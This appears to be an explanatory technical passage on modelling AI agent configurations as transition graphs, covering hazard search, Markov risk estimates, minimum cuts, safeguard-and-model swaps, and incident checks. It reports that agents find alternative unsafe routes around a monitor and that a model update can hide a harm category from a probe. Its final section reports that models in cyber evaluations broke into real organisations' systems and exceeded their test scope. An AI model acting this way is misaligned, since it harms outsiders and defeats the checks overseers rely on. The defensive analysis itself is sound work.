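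A depth limit stops the search after a fixed number of changes. With 20 on/off switches, only 6,196 of the roughly one million configurations are within four flips of the start. *Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration* (Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and Schäfer, 2012) uses a depth limit in a design for self-driving cars that form convoys, where nobody knows in advance which cars will join. A program computes every configuration that the next few changes could produce and blocks changes that would lead to an unacceptable risk. If two orders of changes produce the same configuration, the program examines it only once. Priesterjahn and colleagues note that this method works only for hazards somebody has already identified.

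A search limited to three changes would find nothing wrong with the support agent at the start, because the hazard is four changes away. If the company repeats the search after every change, it will find the hazard as soon as staff turn sending on, when it is still three changes away.

### When the program finds no path

A search that stops at its depth limit, or runs out of time or memory, can rule out known hazards only in the part it covered. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a result of this kind. A tool called Alloy tries every sequence of agent steps up to a set length and checks whether private data can still reach an unauthorized tool. It would miss a leak that takes more steps than that.

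If the queue empties instead, no sequence of *recorded* changes leads to a *marked* hazard. An analyst who forgot the rollback edge would get this result for the support agent after five configurations, even though the program worked correctly. The same happened with the chemical plant before its model included the safety procedures. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise warn that conclusions from their bounded search assume the models of tool results and reviewers' actions include every possibility.

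As with grouped configurations, simplifications should err on the side of caution. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends having the program overestimate the states an agent could be in, then flag any path on which a high-impact action becomes possible before the evidence for it is available. Suppose the analyst of the support agent leaves P out of the nodes. The cautious choice is to assume that a rollback might turn sending on. The search then reports a path of two changes, removing approval and rolling back. Replaying this path from the actual starting configuration fails because the saved file has sending off, but the hazard is still reachable by a longer route.

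Replaying a path to a hazardous configuration quickly confirms it. A finding that no such path exists is harder to check, and Harrison and colleagues thought it unlikely that short proofs of safety always exist, even for their systems with one operation per command. But the set of configurations the search visited can serve as evidence, because a second program can confirm that it includes the starting configuration, that it includes no hazardous or unknown ones, and that no allowed change leads out of it.

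For the support agent without its rollback edge, the condition "sending is off or approval is on" is true at the start, and all four remaining changes preserve it, so it is an invariant. It is false in every hazardous configuration, so none of them can be reached. If an engineer later proposes adding the rollback, reviewers need to test only that change against the condition, and the change fails that test at (0,0,1).

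## Estimating how likely a hazardous configuration is

The support agent can reach a hazardous configuration in four changes, but searching the graph doesn't show whether that is likely to take one year or fifty. To estimate this, an analyst gives every edge a probability. Let p(c, c′) be the probability that a system now in configuration c will be in configuration c′ a month later. For each c, these probabilities add up to 1, including the probability of no change. If they depend only on the current configuration, not on how the system got there, the graph is a Markov chain.

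Let v(c) be the probability that a system starting in c ever reaches a hazardous configuration. Cameron (2022), in *Markov Chains*, a set of lecture notes, proves that v satisfies

v(c) = 1 if c is in H,

v(c) = Σ p(c, c′) v(c′) otherwise,

where the sum runs over every configuration c′. The second line averages over where the system might be next month, and a computer solves the equations for all the configurations together.

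The equations can have more than one solution. If a harmless configuration never changes, its equation is v(c) = v(c), which any number satisfies. Cameron shows that the correct solution is always the smallest one with no negative values, which here is 0. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on finite-state Markov chains* (2005) avoid the ambiguity by setting v to 0 wherever the system has settled permanently without reaching its target.

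### One step from the hazard

In configuration (0,0,1), the support agent's sending and approval are both off, and the saved tool file has sending on. Suppose that each month there are three possibilities:

- With probability 0.02, an engineer rolls back the tool file, and the agent enters the hazard.
- With probability 0.10, somebody restores approval.
- With probability 0.88, nothing changes.

Let v be the probability that the rollback comes before approval is back. Then

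v = 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.88 × v,

so v = 0.02 / 0.12, or about 16.7%. Months in which nothing happens only postpone the outcome, which is why 0.88 drops out. They do matter if there is a deadline. The probability that one of the two changes happens within 12 months is 1 − 0.88¹², or about 78.4%, and a sixth of that is 13.1%.

| Monthly rollback rate | Hazard before approval returns | The same, within 12 months |
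|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 46.6% |

This calculation stops when approval returns, but staff might remove it again later. If r is the probability that the agent ever gets back to (0,0,1) after approval returns, the equation becomes

v = 1/6 + (5/6) × r × v.

With r = 0.5, v rises to 28.6%, and with r = 1 it is 100%. Every reachable configuration of the support agent has a route to the hazard, so if the rates stay constant and nobody retires the agent, it will eventually reach the hazard.

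Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, got the same result from 357 recorded runs of an AI agent. Their states describe how much risk the agent has taken on during one task, and the agent's exposure to sensitive data can only grow. The probability of eventually reaching a violation was 1 from every state, so they used the probability of reaching one within a few steps. A company should likewise estimate the probability of reaching a hazardous configuration within the next 12 months.

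To do that for a whole graph, the program starts with v₀(c) = 1 for hazardous configurations and 0 for all others. It then repeats

vₙ₊₁(c) = Σ p(c, c′) vₙ(c′),

keeping the hazardous configurations at 1. After 12 rounds it has the 12-month probability from every starting point.

### Where the rates come from

The best source is a log of past changes. Suppose the company runs the same agent for many customers, and its logs cover 50 agent-months in (0,0,1). They contain one rollback and five cases of restored approval, so the estimated monthly rates are 1/50 = 0.02 for rollback and 5/50 = 0.10 for restored approval. But a single rollback is too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for its monthly rate runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the log is compatible with every row of the table above.

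An edge that never appears in the log would get a rate of zero, which removes it from the chain even though the search found it. The usual remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds one to the count of every possible change. The counts become two rollbacks and six restorations, which raises the probability that the hazard comes first from 16.7% to 25%. The effect is this large because there are so few events.

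Rates may also depend on history. A team that removed approval last week is probably less likely to restore it than one that removed it a year ago and has forgotten why. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' task records, tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known, and whether rates drift over time. If either test fails, it recommends splitting the records before pooling the counts. Another option for configurations is to add the missing fact to the node, such as how long approval has been off.

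A Markov chain can still be useful when the data fail a test of the Markov assumption. Dhodapkar and Pishori's data also failed such a test, but a monitor that used both the current and previous states caught the same 94.7% of violations as one that used only the current state.

Pooling distorted the estimates more in their study. Across all tasks, agents at "mild" risk had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for agents at "critical" risk. This was partly because mild states were common in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, higher risk was associated with more violations. A change log that combines records from a cautious bank and a careless start-up could mislead in the same way.

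Fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose and recording what happens, can supply part of a rate. Engineers could repeatedly break a tool in a test copy of the support agent and count how often the person on duty responds by rolling back the tool file. If tools fail in 10% of months and 20% of failures lead to a rollback, the monthly rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The experiment measures only the 20%. The 10% has to come from another source, because the engineers decided how many failures to cause. In Qin and colleagues' crash trials, for instance, the undo step failed in a third of the runs because a third of the faults were injected there.

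Without logs or experiments, analysts have to rely on expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. They give assessors reference examples for each level and have them write down their assumptions. An analyst should carry both ends of a band through the calculation. If experts put the rollback rate between 0.01 and 0.10 a month, the probability that the hazard occurs before approval is restored is between 9.1% and 50%. That range is wide, but it may be enough to show that this hazard matters more than one with a range of 0.01% to 0.1%.

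### Catastrophes with no record

For the worst paths, logs contain few or no events. Twelve months without a rollback would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 22% a month. To show that the rate is below 2%, a company would need 149 agent-months with no rollbacks. It could collect those in one month from 149 similar agents, but nobody can do the same for a sequence of changes that ends in a catastrophe. Errors also multiply along a path. If a path needs four changes and the estimated probability of each could be off by a factor of five, the estimate for the whole path could be off by a factor of 625.

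Sometimes the relevant edge is missing from the graph. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based only on past events leave out the last two groups. The paper calls this the Lucretius problem.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate, independent group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which,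 under certain assumptions, the process gives better estimates than past events alone.

Scenario writers would propose edges and hazards missing from the transition graph, and underwriters would assign each a probability range. Underwriters can also temper an exaggerated scenario by showing how many unlikely steps it needs.

### ProbGuard

An agent's behaviour during tasks produces far more data than changes to its settings do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this behavioural data to predict when an agent is about to do something unsafe. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Three yes/no facts describe its state: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

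ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. When the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. ProbGuard then applies Laplace smoothing, but only to possible transitions. A crashed car, for example, can't go on to reach its destination. For each state, a program calculates the probability that an agent starting there will stay safe. During a live run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

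Wang and colleagues also give a bound on the error. If v is the true probability and v̂ the one from the learned chain, then with enough recorded runs

Pr(|v̂ − v| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the property the monitor checks, it takes between 185 and 1,016 runs to get an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% confidence (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05). A stronger guarantee, covering a wider set of safety properties, takes from 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so neither guarantee applies to them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The bound also doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states, so more runs won't help if the three facts leave out something important.

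The monitor still reduced unsafe behaviour in simulated household tasks. These results are for a threshold of 0.9:

| | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Monitor warns the agent, which can replan | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Monitor stops the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the agent looks like the better tradeoff, since stopping it also prevents most of the useful work. The evidence comes from only one study, however. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that the guarantees of such monitors cover single steps or short horizons.

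In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, which makes the longer warnings of very little use.

ProbGuard's states describe steps within a task, such as whether a stove is on, and these can change many times while the agent stays at one node of its transition graph. Its technique therefore carries over to configurations, but its rates and results do not. The technique also needs data that may not exist. In the driving tests, the car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so the stronger guarantee would have needed too many runs to be practical. Configurations that change a few times a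 year could present a similar difficulty, and a company can't repeat a year to collect more data.

### When somebody chooses the next change

Engineers have long used Markov models to estimate how often computer systems fail. Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi observe in *Model-Based Evaluation* that quantitative methods are much less common in security. One reason for caution is that attacks are deliberately timed, unlike disk failures caused by wear.

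Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that fixed probabilities can lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, an attacker will choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. A conventional analysis predicts B, so the defender guards only against B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, and dividing the defence between the two attacks saves an expected 576,000 lives.

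An estimate can also change how likely a configuration is. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of attacks and avoids those ranked most likely. If the support agent's company decides that rollbacks are rare and stops reviewing them, an attacker who learns this has a reason to cause one.

Capable AI agents raise the same problem from inside the system. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a "time-varying failure surface", because an AI system may discover and exploit ways to fail that its designers didn't know about. There is some evidence that agents work around obstacles. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

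The usual reply is to stop guessing what the chooser will do and calculate the worst case. The model for this is a Markov decision process, in which somebody picks an action and chance then determines the result. For example, in a simulated world with slippery floors, described in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), an agent that chooses to move right gets where it intended with probability 0.8 and slides sideways otherwise. If p(c, a, c′) is the probability of getting from c to c′ after action a, the worst-case probability of reaching a hazard satisfies

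v(c) = maxₐ Σ p(c, a, c′) v(c′)

for every configuration outside H. The chooser doesn't need to remember the past to achieve this maximum. One fixed action for each configuration is enough.

Suppose an attacker can break one of the support agent's other tools in any month, hoping that an engineer will respond by rolling back the tool file. If the attacker waits, the monthly probabilities are the same as before. If the attacker breaks a tool, the probability of a rollback is 0.30, approval returns with probability 0.10, and nothing changes with probability 0.60. The equation is

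v = max(0.02 + 0.88v, 0.30 + 0.60v).

The attacker does best by breaking a tool every month, which gives v = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, compared with 16.7% at the fixed rate of 0.02.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, applies this approach to break-ins on computer networks, and it works even when some probabilities are missing. The next step is random where the researchers have data on the probabilities, and the intruder chooses it where they don't. In their example, an intruder wants to take over a database server without setting off an alarm. The best plan is to break into a neighbouring machine first and continue from there, because nothing monitors the traffic between that machine and the server. The only risk of detection is in the first step, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.2. The researchers made up the probabilities behind this figure, so it doesn't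 describe a real network.

This approach is pessimistic. If the analyst treats every change as the attacker's choice and every chosen change succeeds, the worst-case probability is 1 for any hazard with a path to it and 0 for the rest, which adds nothing to the results of the earlier search. This also assumes that an engineer who rolls back a broken tool file is acting to help the attacker.

Brown and Cox suggest a less extreme version, choosing the decision with the best worst case over a limited set of plausible probabilities. For the support agent, if only staff can cause a rollback, that set could include any rollback rate from 0.004 to 0.10, with a worst case of 50%. An analyst should treat a change as a free choice only if an attacker or the agent itself could trigger it or provoke someone else into making it. The rollback in this example meets that condition, so 75% is the safer figure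 for planning unless the company can show that outsiders cannot break the other tools.

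## Choosing which transitions to block and in what order to make changes

The support agent can reach a hazardous configuration only because a rollback may turn sending back on while approval is off. The company can make every hazardous configuration unreachable by changing any one of at least three rules.

| Repair | Configurations still reachable | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Block any rollback that would turn sending on while approval is off | 5 of 8 | Some quick repairs of broken tools |
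| Save and restore sending and approval together | 5 of 16 | Rollbacks that leave approval alone |
| Never let anybody remove approval | 3 of 8 | Summaries without review |

Blocking the rollback adds little work. To repair a tool in (0,0,1), where sending and approval are off and the saved file has sending on, an engineer must make four changes instead of one: restore approval, roll back the file, turn sending off and remove approval again. At the earlier rate of 0.02 rollbacks a month, this would happen about once in every 50 months spent in that configuration. An attacker who keeps breaking tools could make engineers repeat these steps often, but could no longer cause a leak this way.

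If a rollback restores both settings together, each node needs a fourth digit for the saved approval setting, which is why there are 16 configurations. A rollback then always returns to a pair of settings that the agent has already had, and every such pair was safe. But it can also change approval as a side effect. If staff turned approval back on last week and an engineer rolls back a broken tool today, the rollback turns approval off again. And if the harness keeps several old versions, one rollback can turn on both sending and approval, so the harness has to turn approval on first.

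Keeping approval on permanently gives the smallest graph, but staff would have to confirm every internal summary, which is what wore them out before. Tired reviewers approve things without reading them, so the number of reachable configurations is a poor measure of safety. Blocking the rollback is probably the best of the three, provided software outside the agent enforces the block.

### Cutting every path at the lowest cost

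In a larger graph, many paths may lead to many hazards. Let w(e) be the cost of blocking edge e, measured by the useful work that people could no longer do. The analyst looks for a set of edges K that minimises

Σ w(e), summed over every e in K,

such that no path from c₀ to H remains once the edges in K are gone. This is the minimum cut problem, and standard algorithms solve it quickly even on large graphs.

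The support agent's path to the hazard has four steps, and blocking any one of them would close it. Blocking "turn sending on" removes the whole feature. Blocking "turn sending off" requires two guards, because a rollback while sending is on has the same effect. It would also leave staff unable to stop the agent from sending. Changes like that, especially emergency shutdowns, should have a weight so high that the chosen cut never includes them.

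Real guards complicate the calculation because one guard usually blocks many edges. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a different graph, where the nodes are the running tasks of a group of agents. When an agent produces faulty output, the system looks for the set of switches with the lowest total weight that separates every task that used the output from the protected actions. It ignores any switch that would take effect too late. If the switches are nested, meaning that for any two, either they affect separate edges or one affects every edge the other does, a single run of a standard algorithm finds the best set. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

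The result also depends heavily on what is counted as a loss. In one test, a planner gave a home assistant a corrupted device schedule, and the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. Without intervention, 13 faulty commands reached a lamp. Quarantining everything that had used the schedule stopped them all. So did the optimised cut, which minimises the counted loss and here only removed the assistant's permission to command devices. But because Zhan and colleagues had listed the assistant's replies as unprotected, the optimised cut let through about 33 answers based on the bad schedule and no correct ones. Quarantine let through no answers, so it looks better on that test. In other tests, where faults had spread widely, the optimised cut saved 46 percentage points more healthy work.

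A cut also has to work in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models a hidden compromise that ends with agents destroying data across a fleet. One reliable authorisation gate outside the agents cuts every route to that outcome. Without such a gate, the defender has to cut the routes together, for example by isolating both the channel that triggers the attack and the links between agents. The paper notes that "Not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable", and that a permission list interpreted by the model itself doesn't count as a gate.

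### When nobody can block the last step

Suppose the support agent's harness automatically rolls back the tool file whenever a tool crashes, and the company can't switch this off. The company then has to act earlier on the path. Supervisory control is a general method for doing this, which engineers developed for factories and other systems that move between distinct states. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists four aims for the supervisor: keep the system within its requirements, restrict only events it can control, always leave a way to reach a designated goal state, and restrict no more than necessary.

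The calculation starts from the hazards and works backwards:

1. Let W be the set of hazardous configurations.
2. Add to W every configuration from which an uncontrollable change leads into W.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears.
4. Block every controllable change that leads from outside W into it.

If W contains the starting configuration, no set of guards can keep the system safe. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies the method to the actions an agent takes. A program computes the permitted actions in advance, and the harness only looks them up at run time.

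For the support agent, an uncontrollable rollback adds (0,0,1) to W, so the supervisor must stop staff from removing approval while the saved file has sending on. Four configurations remain reachable. However, once staff have used sending, every configuration with sending off has a saved file with sending on, so nobody can remove approval again. If the company wants to return to silent summaries without review, these guards fail the third aim. Adding an edge that saves the current file again fixes this by overwriting the old version. Staff can then safely remove approval once sending is off in both versions.

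### Staying one step away

An analyst can also exclude the safe configurations next to a hazard, whether or not anybody controls the last step. Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, gives a clear version of this idea. She built the model to analyse conflicts between parties such as nations, so its states are outcomes of a dispute, but the part about safety carries over. Some states are forbidden. The boundary B contains every other state from which one party can move directly into a forbidden state F. What remains is

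S_safe = S \ (F ∪ B),

where S is the set of all states under consideration. Any path into F must pass through a last state before F, and that state is in B by definition. So if everybody stays inside S_safe, nobody reaches F.

For the support agent with its rollback edge, the boundary is (0,0,1), and excluding it leaves the same four configurations as the supervisor did. In the earlier version with two switches and no guards, "sending with approval" and "silent without approval" are both one flip from the hazard, so excluding the boundary leaves only the starting configuration, and the company could never change anything. Excluding the boundary makes sense where a guard on the last step might fail and the harm would be irreversible. Elsewhere, a guard on the edge itself is usually enough.

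Kato points out that the result holds only if the parties stay inside the safe region, and it doesn't show that they will. Her example shows another drawback of excluding the boundary. Two nations can each escalate, and if both do, either can start a nuclear war, so mutual escalation is a boundary state. But the threat of escalating in response also deters each nation from going first, and in some versions of the model, excluding the boundary removes that deterrent. A company could make a similar mistake by excluding a configuration that is close to a hazard but needed for recovery, such as one that gives an engineer emergency access.

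The model's "conservative" setting should not be used to choose which transitions to block. The model has four values for whether something is possible (yes, no, contradictory evidence and unknown), and this setting treats the last two as no. That is cautious for a party deciding which of its own options it can rely on, but an analyst who treated doubtful edges the same way would delete possible routes to the hazard.

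### Safety without a search

With the right guards, the company only has to check each kind of change against an invariant, rather than search the graph again after every update. In the system with 20 switches, that means checking 40 change records instead of a million configurations.

For the support agent, the earlier invariant, "sending is off or approval is on", works again once the company blocks the rollback that would break it. If the company instead chooses never to remove approval, the agent is just as safe, but the same property fails as a proof. The property is true in (0,0,1), and a rollback from there breaks it. The agent can never be in (0,0,1), but a proof that checks one change at a time doesn't take that into account. The analyst has to find a stronger property, which is often the hard part, though here it is simply "approval is on". With the automatic rollback, the property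 that works is "approval is on, or sending is off in both versions of the file".

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* puts this argument in formal terms. An adaptation rule p is a function that turns one state of the system, G, into another, and it preserves safety if

Safe(G) implies Safe(p(G)) for every G.

The starting configuration is safe, so if every rule keeps a safe configuration safe, then by induction the system stays safe after any finite series of changes.

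That does not yet establish what the agent does. The paper therefore adds a "bridge" assumption that in every safe state, everything the agent can do complies with its contract, which lists the permitted targets, actions, budgets and disclosures. In the paper's concrete example, a state is safe if a monitor outside the model checks every action, and each rule has to leave the monitor switched on. The agent then complies with its contract however badly a new model behaves, because the monitor blocks whatever the contract forbids.

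The paper therefore cautions that it offers no standalone guarantee. For each deployment, someone has to show that its rules preserve safety and that the bridge holds. For the support agent, the bridge is that if sending is off or approval is on, no message leaves without review. If somebody adds a calendar tool that can email invitations to strangers, a private record may go out in an invitation without either switch changing.

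### From 64-bit to 128-bit encryption

A safe starting point and a safe destination still leave the question of how to get from one to the other. The Michigan State group, Zhang and colleagues, worked through an example in 2004, and Zhang (2007), in *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software*, gives the full calculation. A server encrypts live video and sends it to a handheld computer and a laptop. The operators want to move from 64-bit to 128-bit encryption without stopping the stream. There are seven components:

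- E1 and E2 are the server's 64-bit and 128-bit encoders.
- D1, D2 and D3 are decoders for the handheld. D1 reads 64-bit video, D3 reads 128-bit video, and D2 reads both.
- D4 and D5 are the laptop's 64-bit and 128-bit decoders.

Seven bits, in the order D5, D4, D3, D2, D1, E2, E1, record which components are installed. The starting configuration is 0100101 and the target is 1010010. The server must have exactly one encoder, the handheld has room for exactly one decoder, and both clients must be able to read whatever the server sends. Eight of the 128 possible configurations satisfy these rules. They are the nodes of the safe adaptation graph, and each edge is weighted by the delay it causes to video packets.

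Two natural orders of changes break the rules. If the operators remove the 64-bit components before installing the 128-bit ones, the server temporarily has no encoder, so the video is unprotected. If they switch the encoder before the decoders, the system passes through configuration 0100110, in which neither client can read the video.

Replacing everything in one coordinated step is allowed but costs 150 milliseconds, because the server has to wait until the clients have decoded every packet already sent. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the cheapest path through a graph with costs on its edges, gives a better plan:

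| Change | Configuration afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace D1 with D2 on the handheld | 0101001 | 10 ms |
| Add D5 to the laptop | 1101001 | 10 ms |
| Replace E1 with E2 on the server | 1101010 | 10 ms |
| Remove D4 from the laptop | 1001010 | 10 ms |
| Replace D2 with D3 on the handheld | 1010010 | 10 ms |

The total is 50 milliseconds. The plan depends on D2, which is in neither the starting configuration nor the target. Without D2, the handheld's decoder would have to change together with the encoder, and the lowest possible total would be 120 milliseconds.

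A transition between two safe configurations can still be unsafe if it interrupts an operation, so a decoder, for example, finishes its current packet before the system replaces it. If a step fails before any component has resumed work, the system returns to the previous safe configuration, where it can retry, take another path or wait for a person. This works because the system can remain in any configuration along the path.

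### Swapping a model and its safeguard

An AI model and its safeguard can depend on each other, as an encoder and decoder do. One common safeguard is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags a request when its score passes a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model without changing the probe. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In one other, it fell by at least half, which made the probe more permissive than intended. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, enough that staff would be tempted to switch the probe off.

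A common test, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, would have missed this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) used it to check frozen probes after 12 kinds of update. By that paper's criteria, none of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons had gone stale, because the ranking had barely changed even though the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

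"New model, old probe" is therefore an intermediate configuration that needs its own hazard label. The video example suggests an order that avoids it:

1. Fit a probe and threshold to the new model offline.
2. Install them beside the old ones, so that each probe reads only its own model.
3. Send new conversations to the new model, and let existing ones finish on the old model.
4. Retire the old model, and only then its probe.

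Operators add the new safeguard before the new model and remove the old safeguard after the old model. Removing the old probe first would leave a running model unguarded, just as removing the encoder first exposes the video. This order requires running two models and two probes for a while. It comes from component software, and these studies did not test it on AI systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds that there is generally less evidence for safety controls as agents move from diagnosing problems to changing configurations.

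A safeguard that works with both models could serve as D2. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes monitors that represent a model's activations relative to a set of reference examples, so that they can transfer between models. But its test on updated models also measures ranking, so it doesn't show that a fixed threshold would still work.

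If the old probe has to stay, the company can reset its threshold with stored harmless requests. This returned false alarms to the target rate in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first phase. The stored requests need protection, because when 1% of the set consisted of harmful requests chosen to do the most damage, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests. The company should also test the probe on known harmful requests from every category it cares about. In some runs, an attacker who controlled the model update could hide one category from the probe, and only this kind of test detected it. A later rollback has to restore the old model and the old threshold together, for the same reason as with the tool file.

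Letting each conversation finish in the configuration where it started follows a rule called version consistency. Under this rule, a single version, old or new, must handle a whole transaction, including every smaller task it starts. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, illustrate it with a website whose login service issues a security token and later verifies it. If an update changes the encryption between those two steps, the new version rejects the old version's token, even if the service was idle during the update. For the support agent, each conversation and any subagents it starts would keep the same model, probe and approval software throughout.

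Baresi and colleagues assume that transactions don't interfere with each other and that each ends within a limited time. Agents can violate both assumptions. Conversations running on different versions may share a memory, so the hazard test still has to cover the whole fleet, as it does for any mixed rollout. An agent that works on one task for weeks would keep the old model running that long. The company therefore needs a maximum session length, after which the agent restarts on the new version with only the notes that somebody has checked.

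## Checking the graph against incidents and keeping it current

Guards and careful orderings only deal with changes that are on the graph. The method mostly fails because nobody drew an edge or recorded a field. Searching the graph can't reveal what is missing from it, so someone has to keep comparing the graph with the live system.

### Signs of a missing edge or field

Suppose a program reads the support agent's live settings every hour and saves them as a series of configurations o₀, o₁, o₂ and so on. An analyst can check the series against the graph as follows:

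- If oₜ is not in C, the live configuration matches no node. For example, the agent may be running a model version that the graph doesn't list.
- If no short path of recorded changes leads from oₜ to oₜ₊₁, an edge is missing. Requiring a single edge would be too strict, because staff may make two legitimate changes within an hour.
- If oₜ is in C but the search found it unreachable, an edge is missing even if nobody saw the change happen.

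In the version of the support agent with a rollback edge, the search found no way to reach (1,1,1), where approval is on and sending is on in both versions of the tool file. If the hourly reading shows the agent in this configuration, an engineer may have saved the tool file twice. The configuration is harmless, so a monitor that checks only for hazards would not flag it. But the reading would show the company that its settings can change in a way it hasn't recorded, and other unrecorded changes might be worse.

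A missing field is harder to notice because two different configurations share a node and the log looks normal. The usual sign is that the system behaves differently on two occasions when the graph places it at the same node.

### Evaluations that were supposed to be offline

In cybersecurity evaluations, developers ask a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the evaluations, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew. In September,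 Anthropic reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had happened in January, and Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

A sensible hazard test for these evaluations returns 1 when a model has orders to attack something, can reach the internet, and nothing outside the model would stop an attack on outsiders. By this test, the configuration both companies thought they were running was safe, but the live one was hazardous. They believed internet access was off when it was on, which is (on, off) in the earlier notation that pairs the actual configuration with the believed one. Even with a correct graph, they could have placed the system on the wrong node if the network field recorded what they had agreed instead of what somebody had measured.

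Other fields were wrong or missing too:

| Field | Assumption | Reality | Check before each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off | On | Test every outgoing connection from inside |
| Target's name | Fictional | In one scenario, a real domain had the same name | Search for the name again |
| Limits on where to look | Clear from the exercise | The prompt set none | Read the prompt for explicit limits |
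| Simulated target | Reachable | In two scenarios, models had trouble reaching it | Confirm that the task has a solution |

The check on internet access would have been enough to prevent the incidents, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The other checks would probably have made them less likely.

People outside the team can trigger an edge, for example by registering a domain that matches the target's fictional name. *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company name is unused, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Irregular also warns that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was unused when checked may be taken later. It now wants to revalidate evaluations before each run.

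The same vendor, Irregular, tested models for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during its tests. Irregular describes the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they had one underlying cause. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". On a transition graph, one hazardous configuration led to several different harms. Counting configurations helps in deciding what to repair, but Woodward's objection is right, because that count understates what happened to the victims.

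Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the network setting changes, whereas the old wording described that setting and could become false.

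In another case, matching the live system to the right node would not have been enough. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI still identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The graph's network field would have been correct, but nobody had told the models how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A graph with no field for permitted internet use would not have shown that these instructions were missing.

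### What the models did with the opening

The network configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now blames the configuration error for the models' access to real systems, but also says that the models reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

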